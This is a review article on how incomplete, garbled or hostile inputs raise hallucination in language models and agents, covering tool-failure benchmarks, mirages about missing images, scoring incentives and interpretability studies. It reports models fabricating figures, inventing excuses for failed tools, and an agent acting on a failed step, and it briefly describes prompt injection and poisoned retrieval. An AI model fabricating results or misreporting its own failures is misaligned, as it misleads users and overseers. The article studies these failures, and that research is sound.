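# How malformed and hostile inputs increase fabrication by language models and agents

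## What it means for bad input to amplify hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it presents as fact something that neither its input nor real-world evidence supports. Models do this even when their input is good, but in many of the settings researchers have tested, they do it more often when the input is incomplete, garbled or deliberately false.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a simple case in which an AI system had to report the total revenue in a table. The tool that read the table returned half of the rows and no error message. The system added up those rows and answered "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750. The rows were genuine and the system added them correctly, but it had no basis for saying "across all rows". Someone who saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

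*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark of how models report on failed tools, distinguishes a tool's failure from a model's report of an outcome it never observed. In that example, the missing rows were a tool failure, and the only hallucination was the model's presentation of half a table as the whole.

### How text reaches a model

A language model produces text by predicting one small piece after another. It draws on patterns stored in its parameters during training and on the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, the conversation so far, and anything other software has inserted. In retrieval-augmented generation, for instance, a search program finds passages related to the question in a collection of documents and adds them to the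 window so that the model can base its answer on them.

In a tool call, the model itself requests the information. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The model reads the question and the system prompt, chooses a tool and writes a call with the arguments the tool needs, such as an account number. The tool runs and returns text, called the payload. The model then writes its answer from the question, the system prompt, the call and the payload. A payload is valid if it contains usable data for the question. A reliable model answers from a valid payload and reports that retrieval failed when the payload is invalid.

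The model never reads the database directly. It has only the text returned to it, and if that text omits half the table, there may be no sign that anything is missing.

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, choosing tool calls and reading their results. Many agents also keep a memory between tasks or pass work to other agents. An agent's earlier output therefore becomes part of its later input.

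### Fabrication, relay and invented excuses

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the input, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. If an article states that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary of it states that the regulator rejected the vaccine, the summary is unfaithful, whatever the truth about the vaccine. The two standards mostly coincide when the input is good, but an answer to bad input can meet one and fail the other, so a description of a hallucination has to specify which standard the answer failed.

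Fabrication is a hallucination in which the model asserts a specific value, event or action that it never obtained. Relay is passing on false or unusable content from the input. In an example from Sethi and colleagues, a user asks for a bank balance and the tool returns the garbled value "#Zx!!". A model that answers "$4,182.30" has fabricated, while one that gives the balance as "#Zx!!" has relayed. Sethi and colleagues count both as fabrication, since the tool's output supports neither answer. Separating them is still useful, partly because they call for different checks. A program that compares the figures in an answer with those in the tool results will catch the invented balance but miss the garbled one.

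Suppose an attacker has altered the bank's record so that the tool returns a false balance of $9,000. A model that repeats this figure makes an error, but not a hallucination in the strict sense, because the answer matches its input. If the model adds that the balance rose after a deposit on Friday, and no record mentions a deposit, that detail is a fabrication, even though it supports the attacker's lie. One sentence can contain both errors, and a grader who marks whole answers as right or wrong will not distinguish them.

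A model may also withhold the balance but invent the reason, which Sethi and colleagues call an unfaithful refusal. In their example, a model responds "I am not able to access account balances" when its tool can retrieve them but returned garbage. They label this separately because the model hallucinates the cause of the failure but does not supply a false balance. Judging such a refusal requires knowing what the tool can do. In 336 of their 1,024 test items, the question asked for something outside the tool's declared purpose, so the same excuse would have been true.

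An agent's unsupported claim can take the form of an action. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats an action as hallucinated when it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of earlier steps or what the environment currently shows. In one case, an agent tried to switch a chat window from one colleague, Mike, to another, Mark. The switch failed and the screen still showed the conversation with Mike, but the agent proceeded as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. Clicking a button that does not exist is also a hallucination, but many wrong actions are only mistakes, such as opening the wrong page on an unfamiliar website.

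### Malformed and hostile input

Malformed input is accidentally missing, truncated, corrupted, misspelled or badly structured. Hostile input is input that someone has deliberately made false or misleading.

Inputs are often damaged by accident, and many damaged inputs look normal. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 tools from the ToolUniverse collection, found that missing data or fields were the most frequent type of issue, with 38 occurrences, often inside otherwise valid responses. The sample is illustrative, so the count is not an estimate of how common such faults are. According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a common source of the problem is that many tools return only the first page of a result, or a list cut off at some maximum, without stating what they left out. A stronger model may misread such an interface less often, but it still cannot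 recover a fact that the interface never exposed.

*Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, and the corruption of document collections used for retrieval. It also covers the poisoning of training data, and traces some hallucinations to noisy or incomplete training data. Problems with training data are separate from bad input, because input here means what a model receives when it answers.

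A model often cannot distinguish malice from accident, because the difference lies in someone's intention, which is not in the text. An exchange rate with a misplaced decimal point consists of the same characters whether a clerk mistyped it or a thief planted it, and it may arrive under the same success message. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, traces the hijacking of agents' goals to a related weakness, the lack of a firm separation between data and instructions. A web page that contains orders addressed to an AI system is suspicious, and a string of broken symbols suggests a fault, but a plausible wrong number gives no clue to how it got there.

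Whether a bad input is accidental or hostile matters more for interpreting the experiments than for the model's immediate choice. Unlike an accident, an attacker can choose the question, word the falsehood to suit it and try again after a failure, so a fabrication rate measured on random faults is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. The triggers that Zhang and colleagues selected, such as a page that fails to change after a click, are accidental.

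### Measuring the increase

Input amplification is the rise in the fabrication rate when damaged input replaces clean input and everything else stays the same. Measuring it takes a set of items in two versions. Let N be the number of items, C the number on which the model fabricates with clean input, and B the number on which it fabricates with bad input. There are two natural ways to express the increase:

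- the difference, (B − C) / N, which gives the extra fabrications per item;
- the ratio, B / C, which gives how many times as frequent fabrication has become.

The numbers in the following table are invented. Three models each answer 200 questions about sales tables, once with the full table and once with half its rows missing.

| Invented model | Fabrications, full table | Fabrications, half table | Difference | Ratio |
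|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (5%) | 50 (25%) | 20 points | 5.0 |
| B | 60 (30%) | 100 (50%) | 20 points | 1.7 |
| C | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 0 points | 1.0 |

Neither the increase in fabrications nor the ratio is much use without the other. Damaging the input adds 40 fabricated answers in 200 for both model A and model B, and the ratio for A is much higher only because A started from a low rate. Ratios also become erratic near zero. A rise from one fabrication to five would give the same ratio of 5.0 from only four more fabricated answers, and the ratio is undefined if there are no fabrications on clean input.

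Model C shows why the clean version is needed. It fabricates on half of the damaged tables, as often as B, but the damage is not the cause. A researcher who tested only the damaged tables would conclude that the damage affects B and C equally and A least, even though A has the largest proportional increase in fabrication of the three.

Using the same items in both versions also guards against the damaged set containing harder questions, and it shows which answers changed. Suppose model A fabricated on 6 questions in both versions, on 44 only with the half table and on 4 only with the full one. The difference is (44 − 4) / 200, or 20 points again, and the 4 cases that went the other way give some idea of how much is chance. Sethi and colleagues apply this logic when they compare prompts on matched items using McNemar's test, which considers only the items whose outcome changed. Repeated runs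 help too, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Grading also needs care, because the honest answer may change from a total with the full table to an admission that data is missing with the half table.

In general, we can't assume that the baseline hallucination rate is zero. Cossio summarises a proof that for any computable language model, there is some computable standard of truth on which the model errs for infinitely many inputs. The proof rules out a guarantee of zero across all possible tasks, but it doesn't give a rate for any actual task, so the rate has to be measured.

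Studies of failed tools provide limited evidence of amplification because their headline fabrication rates cover only bad inputs. Kaynar and colleagues ran each model 90 times without a fault and 525 times with an injected fault, but their 17.3% fabrication rate covers only the faulted runs. Every payload in the benchmark of Sethi and colleagues is unusable by design, so there are no clean runs for comparison. Their questions ask the model to copy out a single value, so the clean rate would probably be close to zero, and most of the fabrication they measured would then be amplification. The experiment does not test this assumption.

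### Rates with different denominators

Published fabrication rates also use different denominators. In another invented case, a model receives 100 damaged inputs, declines to answer 90 and fabricates on 8 of the other 10. Its fabrication rate is 8% of all inputs and 80% of answers. Both figures are correct, but comparing one study's rate over inputs with another's rate over answers would be meaningless. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* likens a metric computed only over valid outputs to a count taken over an incomplete page of results, which is the half-table mistake again, made this time by the researcher.

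In *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of the data services that agents query, 94 of 192 complete runs ended with a response of zero rows. Models fabricated a figure in 12% of these silent failures; one answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies" after the tool had returned nothing. As a share of all 192 runs, the rate is about 6%. Kaynar and colleagues used a similarly broad denominator, counting every run with a planned fault, including 118 of 2,100 in which the fault never fired because the agent never made the call that would trigger it. That probably understates the effect of the faults that did fire.

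The numerator varies too. Sethi and colleagues report a fabrication rate, which includes relay, and a "dishonest rate", which adds unfaithful refusals. For the same responses under a neutral prompt, the two rates were 8.43% and 10.17%.

### Errors that grow between steps

Input amplification compares what a model does with damaged input to what it would have done with clean input. An error can also grow as it passes from one step to the next, even when the original input was undamaged. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), a study of a deployed agent, describes a turn in which the agent itself cut a 74-row result to 55 rows, all of them real. The next turn then filtered those 55 rows instead of the original 74. The chain amplification factor measures this kind of growth by comparing the start and end of a chain. A system could score badly on this measure and well on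 input amplification, or the reverse. Usage of "amplification" varies, and *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* uses "silent amplification" for the spread of partial results through the layers between a tool and an agent.

Security guidance tends not to distinguish falsehoods a model generates from falsehoods it relays. OWASP lists "cascading hallucination attacks" as the fifth threat in its guide. These attacks exploit a model's tendency to generate plausible falsehoods, which then spread through connected systems and disrupt decisions. A falsehood can be reinforced through a single agent's memory or self-critique, or through messages between agents. In all four of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker supplies the false content, such as a treatment guideline or an unrealistic exchange rate, so in much of what the name covers, the model is relaying a falsehood, at least at first. Yet OWASP's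 general description of "cascading hallucinations" does not require an attacker. In the example it gives there, an agent mistakes a suspicious financial transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents then validate the mistake and act on it.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses a broader term, "cascading failures", for the eighth of its ten risks. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) defines this as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents and amplifies harm through their chained actions. In its example, a monitoring agent reports ordinary network traffic as a coordinated attack, either because it hallucinated or because someone injected the alert. Other agents accept the report and shut systems down. OWASP's definitions include amplification as part of the threat. They describe how harm could spread but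 not how often it does, so they leave open whether a particular chain of agents enlarges an error or corrects it.

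## Why a model answers confidently when its input is damaged

A model that receives a garbled bank balance sometimes reports that retrieval failed, but models often answer anyway. Researchers have proposed four main explanations: disorder in the input activates concepts that do not belong there, the question contains clues about the missing evidence, developers reward guesses, and familiar names override a tendency to decline. All four could be partly right. However, most of the work on models' internals uses small models, and few of the experiments compare damaged input with clean input, so applying these explanations to a broken tool or a missing file takes some extrapolation.

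### Disordered input and internal concepts

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations, which are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite these lists in a more readable form. It approximates the activations x as a weighted sum:

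x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature or concept. Each f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both inaccuracy and total activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few of its many features. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the inputs that activate it most.

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, studied what happens as input loses its structure. They first gave an image model, CLIP ViT-B/32, 1.3 million images of random pixels. They trained autoencoders on the resulting activations, then checked which of 50,000 real photographs most activated each feature. Although the autoencoders had learned only from noise, many of their features matched a coherent subject, such as bookshelves, sharks or cat faces.

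To test whether these features affect the model's output, the researchers steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations for 32 unrelated photographs. They counted the feature as steerable only if the model relabelled all 32 with that feature's subject. Some features passed, particularly in the early and middle layers, so the model does use some of the directions found in noise. Because the test used real photographs, it doesn't show that the model would report a shark in random pixels.

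Next, Suresh and colleagues damaged ordinary text to different degrees by shuffling blocks of different sizes. They counted the active features in Pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million parameters. At the ninth of its 12 layers, intact text activated 67.6 features on average. Shuffling 30-word blocks raised this to 71.4, ten-word blocks to 80.2, two-word blocks to 130.4 and single words to 149.0. The count hardly changed in the first three layers. Shuffling images had a similar but much smaller effect, and the largest increase was from about 966 features to 1,004.

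The researchers interpret this as the model imposing familiar concepts on input that lacks structure, which they call "conceptual wandering". But these autoencoders learned from ordinary text and images, so they may just need more features to approximate activations unlike any they trained on. In that case, part of the increase would come from the autoencoders used to measure it.

To connect features with hallucination, the researchers had a third model, Gemma 2B-IT, summarise 1,006 articles. A separate program scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). A statistical model that used only the features each article activated at layer 11 explained about 27% of the variation in scores on articles not used to fit it. It also classified scores as above or below the median with 73% accuracy (chance is 50%). When the researchers switched off the ten most predictive of the 16,384 features,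 the average score of the 252 worst summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72. One of these summaries no longer included an invented completion date for a review of elderly care in Wales. Some of this improvement may be an artefact, because almost any change to the worst summaries is likely to lower their average score.

This last experiment used intact articles. Suresh and colleagues showed that damaged input activates more features in one language model, and that certain features predict hallucination in another, but they did not measure whether a language model hallucinates more when its text is shuffled. Their closest result is that the image model mislabelled shuffled images more often than intact ones. But the number of active features only weakly predicted which images it would mislabel, and was no better a predictor for shuffled images than for intact ones.

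The result probably applies best to garbled payloads and badly scanned documents. Shuffling 30-word blocks, which is closer to common accidents such as paragraphs in the wrong order, added fewer than four features, compared with 81 for shuffling single words. The result probably applies less well to missing data, since a table with half its rows missing is still in order and an empty result contains nothing to shuffle. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Suresh and colleagues leave open how the findings apply to models with tens of billions of parameters or more.

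### Hints in the question

Even when the evidence is missing, the question often narrows down the answer. Someone who asks for total revenue expects an amount of money, and an exam question about an X-ray may describe the symptoms and list the possible diagnoses. A model can combine these hints with what it learned in training to produce what the evidence would probably have shown. After the empty search described in *SilentProbe*, for example, "5 to 7 million engineers" was at least the right kind of answer.

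Researchers have studied confident answers to damaged input most directly in vision-language models, which take both images and text. A mirage is a confident answer about an image that is missing, blank or unrelated. Models produce mirages often enough to inflate their scores on standard tests. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) argues that two mechanisms are responsible. One is textual bias, in which the model answers from the text alone. The other is a spurious image, in which the model internally represents visual content that isn't there and answers as if it had seen it.

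Their experiment looked for mirages even when the image was present. They gave two models, Ovis2.5-2B and the larger Qwen3-32B-VL, each question with and without its image. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like, since the image seemed to make no difference. If the model responded without the image that it couldn't see one, they labelled the answer given with the image as non-mirage-like. They set aside unclear cases.

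The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's activations. A probe might succeed just by recognising topics that often lead to mirages, so they had another model reword each question four times and kept the questions for which one wording produced a mirage and another didn't. The two wordings in each pair had the same meaning and the same image.

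The following table gives the accuracy of a linear probe trained on these pairs (chance is 50%) and the share of mirage-like answers that came from questions GPT-5-mini classified as ones a person would need the image to answer. The last column gives the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI), which measures how much the question's text helps the model. PHI is the log-probability the model assigns to the correct answer given the question, minus the log-probability it assigns to that answer when the prompt is only "What is the answer?".

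| Question set | Probe accuracy, Ovis | Probe accuracy, Qwen | Mirages on questions that need the image | Average PHI, Ovis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 72.0% | 98% | −0.41 |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 65.0% | 57.8% | 58% | 1.20 |
| MedXpertQA (expert medicine) | 68.0% | 57.2% | 50% | 0.30 |

On the radiology questions, the text made the correct answer less probable on average, yet the models still produced mirages, so Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that these mirages mostly involve spurious images. On the other two sets, where the text helps more, they infer that both mechanisms operate, which makes mirages harder to detect with a single probe.

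This inference is indirect. The question sets also differ in other ways, such as format: VQA-RAD has free-form and yes/no questions, while the others are multiple-choice. If separating the questions that need the image from those that don't also separated the mechanisms, the probes should have become more accurate, but their accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. A different kind of probe, trained on how activations changed when the image was added, reached about 97%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels also came from comparing answers with and without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the two mechanisms a hypothesis and the evidence correlational, since they did not intervene on the activations to see whether the answers changed.

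If the hypothesis is right, the mechanisms need different remedies. Rewriting test questions to remove hints would reduce textual bias but leave spurious images in place.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

Hints make a guess possible, but a model could still decline to answer. A group of researchers, mostly at OpenAI, argues that the usual way of scoring models discourages them from doing so. They first made the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), and the latest version is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*.

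Part of the argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model that generates only valid answers must in effect be able to tell valid answers from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error rate of a pretrained model:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's own probabilities fail to separate valid statements from random errors in an even mixture of the two. V is the set of valid answers, and E is the set of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to make small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so the misclassification rate is high and the model makes errors even if its training text contains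 none. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Damaged input can leave a model in the same position, although the bound does not directly concern such input. A customer's current bank balance isn't in the training text and can't be inferred from a pattern, so if the tool that looks it up returns garbage, the model has no way to determine the balance.

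Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, however, a correct answer scores 1 point, while an error and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess scores p on average, so guessing is better than abstaining even when p is only 1%. If each error instead loses L points, a guess scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is greater than L / (1 + L).

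| Penalty for an error (L) | Guess with a 10% chance | Guess with a 60% chance | Guess with a 95% chance | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.95 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.90 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | +0.80 | 75% |
| 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | +0.50 | 90% |

A tendency to guess rather than abstain can explain why damaged input increases fabrication, as well as why models hallucinate in general. For example, a model might have a 95% chance of answering correctly from a full table and a 10% chance from a corrupted one. If it always answers, it makes an average of 5 errors per 100 questions with full tables and 90 with corrupted ones. If it abstains whenever its chance is below 75%, it still makes 5 errors with full tables but none with corrupted ones. The damage removes the same information under either policy, but the policy determines how much of that loss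 turns into fabrication.

There is strong evidence that common tests favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Scoring by accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

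GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7% when its questions included an instruction to make its best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. This short instruction turned most of its abstentions into wrong answers. At least in this model, declining to answer depends heavily on what the prompt implies about guessing.

It is less clear how much scoring contributes to hallucination in current models. Kalai and colleagues tested finished models rather than training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that data, rewards and training methods often change together between complete systems, so a difference between systems can't be attributed to any one of them. The comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini has this weakness. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*,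 a summary of the argument, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but argues that they encourage guessing.

Stating the right incentive does not solve the problem either. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how errors would affect their scores. With penalties equivalent to 3 or 9 points per error, all four did worse than if they had declined every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose but still overestimated their chances of being right. When the input is damaged, a model also has to recognise the damage before it can adjust for its lower chance of being right.

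### Recognition of familiar names

A model might judge its chances of answering correctly by whether it recognises the subject of the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two sizes of Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features in the models that were active almost only for known names and others that were active almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, the "known" feature responded to *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" feature to the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

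To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names in each category. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of them. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often, while strengthening the "known" feature had only a slight effect in the same direction. In one case, the model normally declined a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. The interventions were large, about twice the size of the activations they altered, and had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

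According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. On this account, the model declines to answer by default, but features for familiar names suppress that default. The model hallucinates when these features suppress the default even though it lacks the knowledge to answer.

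This would help explain some failures with damaged input. If a search for a famous company's latest sales returns nothing, the company's name is still familiar, so the "known" features may push the model towards answering even though it lacks the figure. The model should abstain more often when the same search fails for an obscure company. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this, since their questions relied on memory alone.

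Kazei tested the account on three small models and found that it does not hold for all of them. The test used 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts from before the models' training ended, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. Qwen3-1.7B got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and declined none. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. It seems to answer by default and to decline when a date suggests that the question is too recent, whether or not it knows the answer. Llama 3.2 3B was closer to the pattern in Claude, declining 475 of the 487 recent questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to training after pretraining.

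Kazei also found a direction in Qwen's activations that affects whether the model starts to refuse. Pushing the activations along it caused up to 100% of previously wrong answers to open with phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only about 30% ended as actual refusals. In the rest, the model answered the question anyway. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers, while nearly all correct answers stayed correct, so the direction has little effect on factual recall.

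### Where the explanations conflict

Each explanation fits some kinds of damage better than others. If disorder is the main cause, fabrication should be worst with scrambled text and images and should increase with the degree of scrambling. If models fill in answers from hints, they should fabricate most when the evidence is absent and the question is detailed. Under the scoring argument, fabrication should occur wherever a model has learned that declining to answer earns no credit, and changing the stated rewards should change the rate. Under the familiar-name account, missing data should do more harm when the subject is famous.

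Two of these predictions conflict when a name is misspelled. Ferrando and colleagues found that "Michael Joordan" activates the "unknown" feature, which should make the model more likely to decline to answer, so a typo could reduce fabrication. The work of Suresh and colleagues suggests that a typo could increase fabrication by making the input less orderly, though one extra letter is a very slight disturbance. Neither group measured whether such a typo changes how often a model fabricates.

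Models sometimes answer confidently after receiving empty results. The disorder explanation has trouble accounting for this because empty results contain no noise. Hints in the question and a habit of guessing explain it more easily.

Findings also differ on whether hallucination has an identifiable signature inside the model. *HalluSAE* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations with sparse autoencoders, links individual features to specific types of error, such as confusing one name with another or shifting a number. Kazei searched 32,768 features in Qwen3-1.7B and found none that marks a wrong answer in general. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected topic and phrasing. The findings may differ partly because the two searches had different targets, since features for particular errors could exist without one common to all errors. Kazei also searched only one layer,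 with an autoencoder that captured about half of the variation in the activations.

None of these explanations is needed when half a table arrives without an error message, as in the revenue example. A model can then give a wrong total without guessing. This is silent ingestion, which means accepting damaged data as valid when first reading it. Even a model that always abstained when uncertain could do this.

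## Questions about images and files that were never supplied

When a file fails to upload, the model receives only the question and should respond that the file is missing. Most research on whether models do this uses images, because researchers can remove an image from a question without changing anything else.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this failure in *Mirage*. In their definition, a model produces a mirage when it describes an image it never received without expressing uncertainty or treating the image as hypothetical. They distinguish this from hallucination, which they define as adding ungrounded details to an otherwise valid task. A mirage is still a hallucination in the ordinary sense, because nothing supports the description. Later studies broadened the term "mirage" to cover blank and unrelated images, and this broader sense has less obvious boundaries.

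If a user asks which bone is broken in an X-ray, the answer "the left collarbone" is a mirage when no X-ray arrived or when the upload produced only a black rectangle. In the second case, "The image is completely black" is not a mirage, because it describes the input accurately.

If the image is a photo of a dog, the answer "the left collarbone" is again a mirage, but "this is a photo of a dog" is not. Another patient's X-ray is harder to judge. If it does show a broken left collarbone, the answer matches the image the model received, and the model is repeating an error the hospital made when it mixed up its files.

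A model can sometimes guess the right answer from the question alone. If asked for the colour of the ripe banana in a missing photo, it will probably be right if it answers "yellow". The answer is still a mirage if the model implies that it looked at the photo, but not if it says "I can't see a photo, but ripe bananas are usually yellow". A mirage can therefore be correct in every detail, so checking answers for accuracy won't reliably catch it.

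### Descriptions of missing images

To measure how often mirages occur, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions, without any images, to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. Responses that did neither counted as mirages.

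On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. The judge could miss an invented diagnosis that included the word "probably", and it could wrongly count a confident general answer that never referred to an image.

Many of the invented answers were specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate number and said a crowd contained exactly 98 people. When the researchers asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with appropriate anatomical detail. GPT-5 also wrote a chest X-ray report in the usual clinical format, concluding that there was no acute abnormality.

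Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and the models' descriptions of real images, even in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. They observed this by reading the outputs, and their methods don't include a blind test of whether people could tell the two apart. Still, nothing in the kidney answer shows that there was no slide. A doctor who saw only the answer would have to check the original request or compare the answer with another model's to find out.

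The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five types of medical image. The prompt said an image was attached, though none was. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. These diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, so someone whose photo of a mole failed to upload could be told they have skin cancer. The experiment tested only one model, with a prompt that pressed for a diagnosis, so the distribution may differ for other models and prompts.

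The same models detected missing images more often in consumer chat applications than when accessed through an API. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the applications have extra safeguards. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed the difference. Software could easily send a line like that after an upload fails.

### High scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks, with and without the images or video. Without the visuals, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with medical ones towards the top.

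These ratios overstate how much the text reveals, because they include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% correctly without images and 76.0% with them. Random guessing would score 25%, so the text added about 23 percentage points and the images 28. The researchers report that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images in every case they tested, but in this case that no longer holds after subtracting the score expected from guessing.

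The prompts for the multiple-choice tests also told models that they must select an answer. A model can follow that instruction without claiming to see an image. The scores measure how much a model can infer from the question, while Phantom-0 is better evidence of how readily it invents an image.

The wording of some tests reveals a lot about the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On a held-out test, it outscored all the leading image models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the text-only model had no X-rays to examine, a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence that a model has examined the images.

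A common way to find questions that a model can answer without the image is to tell it that the image is missing and ask it to guess. This probably misses some of them. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when told to guess than when the researchers left out the image without comment. The researchers infer that the model works differently when it assumes an image is present. But the guessing prompt also asked for a reason, which may have affected the scores.

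Asadi and colleagues' alternative, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks. On one of them, MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter keeps only questions that every model got wrong from the text alone, including those with misleading wording, so it probably selects unusually hard ones. They recommend using the remaining questions only to compare the models involved in the filtering.

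### Blank and unrelated images

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models with images that were present but useless. They paired each question in turn with its correct image, another image from the same domain, one from a different domain and a black image. The resulting 19,004 items covered medical images, documents, scene text, video and academic subjects.

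The paper reports mirage rates of 57.3–75.0% under an ordinary prompt. These rates are shares of all items, including the quarter with correct images, which can't produce a mirage under the paper's definition. The highest possible rate is therefore 75%, which several models reached. The following table multiplies the rates by 4/3 to give the share of invalid images that led to a mirage. Its last column gives the share of invalid images that the model accepted as relevant when the prompt asked it to both classify the image and answer the question.

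| Model | Mirages, ordinary prompt | Invalid images accepted when asked to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | almost 100% | 79% |

The stronger models could often recognise an unsuitable image when asked, but otherwise rarely mentioned the problem. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because for the ordinary prompt the judge checked only whether the response expressed uncertainty. It therefore also counted confident, accurate descriptions of the wrong image as mirages.

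*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) measured how the mirage rate changes when the judge has information about the image. One judge was given only the model's response, and another was also given a caption of the image the model had received. The second judge did not count a response as a mirage if it acknowledged the problem or described what an unrelated image actually showed. Across ten models, mirage rates on invalid images were 70.0–97.9% with the first judge and 45.0–88.2% with the second.

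Even the lower figures are probably too high. When people labelled 420 responses, they agreed with only about 60% of the second judge's mirage verdicts, after weighting for how the responses were sampled. Mirages are common in these models, but the measured rates depend heavily on the judge.

Larger models may do somewhat better. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate measured by the second judge fell from 45.0% with 7 billion parameters to 38.6% with 32 billion and 28.1% with 72 billion.

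### Training on impossible tasks

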